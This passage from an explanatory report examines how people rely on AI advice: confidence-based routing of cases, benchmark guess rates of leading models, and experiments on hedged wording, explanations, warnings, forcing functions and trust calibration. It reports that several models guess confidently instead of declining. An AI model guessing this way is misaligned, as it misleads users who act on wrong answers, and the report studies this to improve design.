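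They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. Overall, seeing the AI's probability reduced the time people took and their use of outside sources by about a tenth. The researchers estimate that this lowered accuracy only slightly on their task. The loss could be larger on unfamiliar cases where the AI's confidence is misleadingly high.

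The gain from involving people also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people. That policy would be only negligibly more accurate than having the AI judge every statement.

The earlier study of radiologists, which shares two researchers with this one, reached a similar conclusion about design. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless the mistakes radiologists make in using the AI's information can be corrected. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests two ways to correct these mistakes: training people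 to reason better about probabilities, and building AI tools that focus on information the person isn't already using, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors.

### Checking familiarity before confidence

The case for dividing work by confidence depends on calibrated probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues consider this a fairly weak requirement, because a developer with enough known answers can correct the probabilities, and can do so again if conditions change slowly. But an office that meets a new kind of case has no known answers for it yet. If the model is highly confident about such cases, as the agency's second model was about the 250-square-metre flat, a policy based on confidence will let the model decide them alone.

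An office can guard against this by running the detector first, sending every flagged case to a person whatever the model's confidence, and sorting only the remaining cases by confidence. In the example with 1,000 cases, 135 go to a person at the first step. The 95 false alarms still take up that person's time, but clerks no longer learn from them to ignore warnings, because the clerks never see them. The person needs a way to judge the case without the model, such as a visit to the flat or recent sales of similar flats, or their estimate will be poor too.

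The 10 unfamiliar cases that the detector misses are still a problem, because the model will decide any of them that it is confident about. The office can lower the detector's threshold so that it misses fewer, but people will then have more cases to handle.

Routing unfamiliar cases to a person also requires spare staff for periods when conditions change. If the share of unfamiliar cases rises from 5% to 20%, flagged cases increase from 135 to 240 per 1,000. An office with only enough valuers for 150 will then have a backlog and be tempted to let the model handle the rest just when the model is least reliable.

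## How an AI assistant should express doubt

The agency can send very large flats to a valuer because it knows which sales it used to fit its line. Someone who asks a chatbot what a 250-square-metre flat is worth cannot tell whether the model's training text covered flats of that size. The reply will be fluent either way, and may include a price per square metre and plausible reasons. A designer could add a confidence figure, but in ordinary conversation the assistant has to express doubt in words. This helps only if the assistant expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong, and does so in a way that readers act on.

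### How often leading models guess

A test that gives a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one rewards guessing, because a guess can't score worse than "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its questions cover business, law, health, software and other fields. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses:

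guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The formula excludes right answers, so the rate describes what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

The OpenAI figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The others date from October 2026, when the firm also released *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

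| Model | Developer | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of right answers of any model, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess at most of the others.

We can see what these rates mean for a user by combining them with the test's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which implies roughly the following results.

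| Out of 100 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 17 | 37 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 21% | 7% |

Opus gives about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than the other model, and about 13 more wrong ones. The questions are hard, so both models should make fewer errors on everyday ones.

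Guess rates can change quickly between model versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the test, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer when they are unsure, but they seldom do once an AI has given an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that hardly appear in online text, which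 makes them unfamiliar cases for a model trained mostly on such text. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment (1a), people could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used recorded answers. People had to ask for these in experiments 1b, 2 and 3, but saw them automatically in experiment 4. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

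| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some must therefore have accepted a wrong answer from the AI in place of a right one they had or could have reached, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

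In experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI gave an average rating of 30 and were right 28% of the time. Those with AI gave an average of 76 and were right 10% of the time.

Under the payment rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, paid participants without AI were right on 27% of questions and wrong on 32%, so they lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI were right on 16% and wrong on 76%, so they lost 6 cents per question and would have done better to decline all six.

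Payment helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. In experiment 3, it also reduced how often they consulted the AI, from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can still use their own judgment if they have a reason to. Payment also made people with AI decline more often in experiments 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without AI.

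The researchers argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its answers were usually wrong. But participants had little reason to suspect this. Someone whose chatbot is normally right about films could reasonably expect it to be right about a turtle, and so see no need to decline. The study shows that people failed to notice bad advice, but not that they would have been wrong to trust an assistant with a better record.

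The study doesn't measure how much harm assistants do in general. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The experiments also didn't vary how the AI worded its answers, so they don't show whether expressing doubt would have made people more willing to decline.

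### The wording of doubt

A language model's internal probabilities may contain useful information that never reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, describes this loss as two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference in reliability between the model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people do.

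For example, suppose a model has 90% confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. If it words all its answers with the same assurance, readers might put the chance of a right answer at 85% for the first half and 80% for the second. Their estimates are then off by 17.5 points on average. They also see almost no difference between the two halves, so they don't know which answers to check.

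Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report that the gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when explanations were worded to reflect the model's internal confidence.

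It also matters whose doubt the words express. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that readers take "it's not clear" to mean that doctors disagree, rather than that this answer may be wrong.

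Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, measured how the phrase introducing a model's answer to a trivia question affected how often people relied on that answer instead of looking it up.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
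| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. No phrase with "maybe" persuaded more than 8% of people, and that drop is much too large to be due to chance.

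These figures show that "maybe" has almost the same effect as a refusal when people have an easy alternative. An assistant that says "maybe" about an answer with an 80% chance of being right will send nearly everyone to look it up. The figures don't show how likely people thought each answer was to be right, because it can be sensible to check an answer that is probably right if looking it up takes ten seconds.

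### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually give reasons for an answer without being asked, and readers may take these as evidence that the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included clickable sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, which did not necessarily reflect how the model reached it.

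| Added to the answer | Effect when the answer is right | Effect when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | More reliance | More reliance |
| Sources | More reliance, but less than with an explanation | Less reliance |

People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none at all. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. The researchers also hadn't inserted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious.

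Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. This is a drawback because a user who asks "How do you know?" might discover a mistake.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found a similar pattern among non-experts who checked claims with an AI's help. They looked at the underlying evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

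Citing sources has limits too. Kim and colleagues note that people in the medical search experiment rarely clicked on the links, and that assistants often cite inaccurate sources or make statements their sources don't support. For an unfamiliar case, a source can also be genuine but irrelevant. A link to average prices in the owner's district would make a valuation of the 250-square-metre flat look well supported, even if the average came only from sales of flats under 100 square metres.

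An assistant could also give reasons why its answer might be wrong. Palod and colleagues tested this with high school graduates who had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry but would struggle to solve problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were right. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers, and the others also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

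| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was 40.9% with arguments on both sides and 47.3% with no explanation.

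The paper describes arguments on both sides as the only format that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is thin, because people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments, and with about 200 judgments per group, a difference of six or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even the best groups were wrong about four times in ten. Arguments on both sides may suit lay users better than experts, since they helped most when people weren't confident they could solve the problem themselves.

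### General and specific warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the warning as without it. In another, measures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements.

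More specific information looks more promising, such as the descriptions of an AI's behaviour that Cabrera and colleagues tested. Highlighting the words a model is least confident about has also changed users' behaviour, and so has telling them that no data exist on the question. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a company's chatbot would say this unprompted.

*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) is a pilot study that compared the two kinds of warning. Its 18 participants took a history quiz with answers from an AI assistant. Six saw no warning, six saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and six saw warnings about the specific problem in an answer. The table shows how often each group answered correctly.

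| AI's answer | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtly wrong or biased | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Clearly wrong | 56% | 69% | 81% |

Specific warnings helped most, but the general notice also seems to have helped, unlike in the experiment with medical students. With six people per group, one or two careful readers could account for much of either difference. The researchers had also prepared the wrong answers themselves, so they knew where the errors were. A real system would miss some errors and warn about some right answers.

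One participant in the pilot by Zhu and colleagues asked why a system able to issue a warning didn't simply give the right answer. If software can identify a false sentence and find the correct fact, the assistant should correct the sentence before anyone reads it. Warnings are for cases where the software can detect that an answer is doubtful but can't find a better one, such as when the training text barely covered the subject.

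A general notice may not protect the company much either. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### What hedging costs

Expressing doubt about a correct answer makes people less likely to rely on it. In the trivia experiment, 68% of people relied on an answer that began "I would answer it's", and 4% relied on one that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The table uses these rates to compare how three policies would perform for a hypothetical assistant that answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right.

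| Policy | Right answers used | Wrong answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Never express doubt | 544 | 136 |
| Express doubt on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 493 | 59 |
| Express doubt on every answer | 32 | 8 |

Selective doubt prevents 77 uses of a wrong answer and loses 51 uses of a right one, while doubt on every answer prevents 128 and loses 512. Whether selective doubt is worth the lost right answers depends on what people do instead. If they can look up the answer in ten seconds, they lose only ten seconds. If they need to know whether a rash needs a doctor tonight and nobody else is awake to ask, they may lose the only good advice available.

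The result in the last row probably wouldn't last. If "maybe" comes before every answer, it doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones, and regular users are likely to start ignoring it. They would then follow wrong answers as often as if the assistant had never expressed doubt, and would also ignore a "maybe" that mattered. With selective doubt, 60% of the doubtful answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the others, so users who check both kinds will learn that the assistant's doubt is informative. The trivia figures can't show how users' behavior would change over months of use.

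An assistant can express doubt selectively only if its confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong. If it is confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases, better phrasing won't help. Developers would have to improve the confidence signal or use another signal, such as whether a search finds a source for the claim.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how they should express doubt. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

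OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions ranked possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and the update dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

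The 2025 ranking places a hedged answer above no answer if it is right and below no answer if it is wrong, but doesn't specify by how much, so some judgment is necessary. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Both the AA-Omniscience net score and the payments in the film experiments work this way. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the assistant should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The same model might therefore reasonably guess in a pub quiz but decline to give the dose of a medicine.

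These documents state aims, and the guess rates suggest that several leading models still fall well short of them. A good reply to the owner of the 250-square-metre flat might give a rough figure of 1,050,000 euros, explain that this is extrapolated from the prices of much smaller flats, and say that the true value could be several hundred thousand euros lower or higher. It could then suggest looking for recent sales of flats above 200 square metres or paying for a valuer's visit.

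## Asking for a first judgment and preparing users

People can accept a model's advice without thinking about it, even when it comes with a confidence figure, a prediction set or a warning. For example, an owner who reads a hedged reply can still write down 1,050,000 euros and ignore the rest. Designers can also keep the display the same and change what people do before and after they see it. They can ask people for their own answer first, tell them about the model's weaknesses before they start, or let them practise and find out when the model was right.

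### Thinking before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice. They showed 199 US adults photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else.

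Two of the designs showed the advice immediately. In the three forcing designs, people answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people in each design chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
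| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost on questions where the AI gave wrong advice. People with no AI got 49% of these questions right.

The forcing designs also brought no gain over all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% when the advice appeared at once, so the extra thought also led them to reject some good advice. This trade-off improves as the AI gets worse. If the AI were wrong on half of the questions and people responded in the same way, they would be right 47% of the time with the forcing designs and 40% without them. An office that expects many unfamiliar cases therefore has more to gain from these designs than one that expects few.

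Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. Their experiment supports making people stop and think, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though both differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more and liked it better did worse when it was wrong. This may be partly because people who accept advice readily find the work pleasant. Whatever the cause, it is another reason not to choose a design by asking users which they prefer.

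The benefit varied with how much a person enjoys mental effort, which psychologists call "need for cognition". Among people who scored high on this trait, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct replacements under wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Low scorers seem to have stopped to think too, but it helped them less with the harder half of the task.

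### Revealing the advice in stages

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, divided the process into more steps. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles where they had to find the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their own answer each time. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

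| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. Explanations did improve accuracy in a later experiment by the same researchers, which used verbal logic questions. People who saw a written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

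The screen stated that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Comparing that figure with the students' 50% overstates how much of the AI's help they wasted. Each half of the experiment ended once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times, so disagreements made up a large share of the puzzles. When two solvers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the AI will normally be less accurate on those puzzles than overall. The percentages that Cohen and colleagues report for 206 disagreements imply that the AI was right in about 52% of them. A student who always switched to the AI's answer would have done little better than the students did.

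The 76% figure also only roughly summarized the accuracy of two models. One had scored 87.9% on its own test data, and the other had solved 10 of the 16 puzzles in the experiment.

When students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 36% if they had given it the highest. This is sensible if people are usually right when they feel sure. But people who trust their own beliefs too much, like the fact-checkers described earlier, may end up defending their first answer. The study can't show whether answering first improved decisions, because every student answered first.

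### Telling people about the model's limitations

A designer can prepare people once, before they start, instead of adding a step to each decision. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared five introductions to an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. The participants were 418 UK adults, chosen to represent the population. For each of 15 photographs, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score from 0 to 100. The reliability score used the nearest-neighbour method to measure how closely the photograph resembled the training data. In one example the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was 11, so the AI strongly predicted melanoma in a photograph that had little in common with its training data.

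One group saw no example predictions in the introduction. Of the next three groups, one saw examples in which the AI was confident, one saw examples in which it was unconfident, and one saw an example of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a great deal even though the skin is the same.

Only the explanation of this limitation reliably changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with the introduction without examples. It did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst made no detectable difference either.

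People who had learned about the limitation trusted the predictions more (about 73 out of 100) than people who had seen no examples (about 67). Perhaps frankness about a weakness makes a developer seem more competent, but the study didn't test this. Designers should therefore test a disclosure meant to make people careful before using it, because it may reassure them instead.

Ventura and colleagues judged people's trust by comparing their average rating with overall measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of the 15 predictions that were right. This can show whether someone trusts the AI too much in general, but not whether they trusted the right predictions or paid attention to a reliability score of 11. The participants also only gave ratings and had no decision to make about the patient.

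Participants showed no detectable improvement over the 15 cases. Their trust fell by about 3 points from the first case to the last, but this trend was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for the five introductions. The researchers also tried to model how well trust matched performance from case to case, but could not get reliable estimates. Participants never learned which photographs showed a melanoma, so they could not find out which predictions deserved their trust.

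### Stating the risk of error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether it matters if a developer reports an AI's accuracy as "80% correct" or "20% wrong". Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They first had to show that they could apply a simple rule, which for half of them was that more dark cells than light meant disease. An imaginary AI then advised them on 60 samples. It was always wrong about one mixture of cells, which made up ten of the samples, and always right about the others. Afterwards, participants classified more samples without the AI.

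The table shows how often people misclassified the mixture that the AI always got wrong. The three experiments had 175, 198 and 243 participants.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
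| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error, and the groups in their first experiment ranked in the order they expected. But the two ways of stating the figure did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was that, in the second half of their work with the AI, people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people given no figure. Earlier research by Kim and Song, which the paper cites, found that both versions made people less willing to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between them. Stating the error rate takes no extra effort and may help a little, so it is a reasonable default.

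The general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes worked well in the second experiment, but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. People who never had the AI's help made errors on only 4% of these samples, so nearly all the errors in the other two groups came from following its advice.

In the third experiment, over 80% of the people who used the AI said it had made errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong. Telling them that the AI fails on one particular mixture of cells would probably have been more useful, but the researchers did not test such a message.

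Explaining the accuracy figure doesn't solve this problem either. In two experiments with 281 and 248 people, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested analogies with familiar things as a way to explain a loan model's accuracy. The analogies did not lead people to rely on the model more appropriately. The researchers suspect that people relied on it too little because they overrated their own skill at judging loans, which explaining the model's accuracy would not correct.

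### Practising on the model's mistakes

People might learn more from finding a model's errors than from reading about them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Each person judged two batches of ten reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction.

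Between the two batches, three of the four groups "debugged" eight of the AI's predictions. They said whether each prediction was right, corrected the highlighting where it seemed misleading, and then saw the right answers. The fourth group judged eight more reviews as usual, without feedback.

The debugging did not help. Average accuracy in the three groups fell from 67% to 63%. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time before the debugging and 28% afterwards. This fall in reliance was not statistically significant, and the changes did not differ clearly between the four groups. Tiredness may therefore explain some of the decline, since the session lasted 51 minutes on average.

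The training was also poorly suited to these users. Across all groups, people thought the AI had been right about 5.8 times out of ten in the first batch, when it had been right eight times. They needed to trust it more, but the researchers had deliberately made the AI wrong in half of the eight debugging examples to encourage a critical attitude. Someone who learned from those examples that the AI was right half the time would be badly prepared for a batch in which it was right 80% of the time. Trainers who choose mostly difficult cases should at least tell people how common such cases are in ordinary work.

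### Learning to correct a confidence figure

With enough feedback, people can learn to mentally correct a model's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge 50 answers from an AI. Each time, people watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

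The AI was right half the time. For some people its reported confidence was too high, and for others it was too low. For one group the confidence levels were reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 answers | Correct judgments, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
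| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who worked with an overconfident AI ended up doing as well as those who worked with the standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. By the end, 44% of people in that group had still not learned, meaning that they were right on no more than 60% of their last 20 answers, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. It is easier to learn that a stated confidence of 80% is too high than to accept that it signals a probable error.

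Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula. If c is the confidence that the AI reports and v is the chance that the person gives it of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithms turn each probability into log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the person's belief in all of the AI's answers. Sensitivity to confidence, w, is how strongly that belief changes with the displayed confidence. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person's belief equals the displayed confidence. With w = 0, they ignore the displayed confidence, and with a negative w, they trust an answer less when it is higher.

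After each answer, the person compares what happened with what they expected, v. The surprise is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. Baseline trust changes by the surprise times a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by the surprise times log(c / (1 − c)) times its own learning rate. The rates can differ between people, and between right and wrong answers. The model correctly predicted 75% of people's individual judgments.

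For people who faced the overconfident AI, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9 on average, while w rose from about 0.6 to 2.8. Putting these values into the formula gives the following beliefs.

| Confidence shown | Believed chance of being right, at the start | Believed chance of being right, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 70% | 32% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% |
| 80% | 81% | 88% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |

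People learned to doubt the AI when it reported 50% or 60% confidence and to believe it more firmly at 90%, because in this experiment its most confident answers were nearly always right. The best rule was to accept only answers above about 75%, but by these averages people would still accept an answer at 70%.

In the reversed group, people who learned ended with a w of −2.15. Those who didn't learn ended with a w close to zero, because they had stopped believing the confidence figures but hadn't worked out how to use them.

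### Why feedback matters

Participants in the skin study did not measurably improve over 15 cases, while those in the dots study improved greatly over 50. The most likely reason is feedback, since the skin group never saw a diagnosis and the dots group learned the right answer every time. This is an inference from two separate experiments that also differed in other ways. The dots task was longer and had only one figure to interpret, which was so informative that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. Few real models separate their right and wrong answers so well.

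The hotel reviews show that a little feedback on unrepresentative examples isn't enough. Li and Steyvers add that learning would probably be harder if results came late or not at all, as they do for a lender or an estate agent. An office can shorten the delay by letting staff practise on past cases with known outcomes. A clerk could work through 50 old sales in an afternoon and see the price after each one.

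### When the lesson stops being true

However, most past sales were of ordinary flats, and what a clerk learns from them may be wrong for a flat of 250 square metres. This concern is inferred from the formula, and no experiment in this section tested it.

Suppose the agency's model reports its confidence, and a clerk has learned through practice to interpret it as in the last column of the table. This works well on ordinary flats, where practice has improved the clerk's judgment. But on very large flats, the model's answers at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Practice has made the clerk's judgment of these flats worse, because it has raised the probability that the clerk believes such an answer from 87% to 99%.

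The clerk would also be slow to notice. If the clerk learned at the average rates of people who faced the overconfident AI, a first wrong answer at 90% confidence would lower the clerk's trust in the next such answer from 99% to 97%, and five wrong answers in a row would lower it only to 73%. In practice, trust would fall more slowly, because large flats are rare and right answers about ordinary flats would keep restoring it.

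When the clerk does learn to trust the model less, that distrust also applies to cases where the model is still accurate, because the formula uses one b and one w for all cases. After those five errors, the clerk would give an answer at 80% confidence a 30% chance of being right, down from 88%, even for an ordinary flat on which the model is as good as before. In the betting game described earlier, a few confident errors similarly made people worse at using later figures that were informative.

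To avoid this, people need to learn separate lessons for familiar and unfamiliar cases, so they must be able to tell the two kinds of case apart. A warning flag could help by marking the cases to which their usual experience doesn't apply. Trainers could also include a block of unfamiliar cases with known outcomes, making clear that the block is separate and that such cases are rare, and how rare. If conditions change for all cases, as they did for the elderly heart patients, staff would need to practise again on recent outcomes.

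Asking for a first judgment has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the model's record. A clerk who writes down an estimate based on nearby sales before seeing the model's estimate can compare the two, however well the model has done on small flats.

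## Testing the interface before people depend on it

A warning flag that worked in someone else's experiment may not stop an office's own staff from following a bad prediction. The office can test this by giving staff past cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and recording their decisions. It also has to choose the right measure, because the share of correct decisions may hardly change even if the flag works perfectly.

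### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

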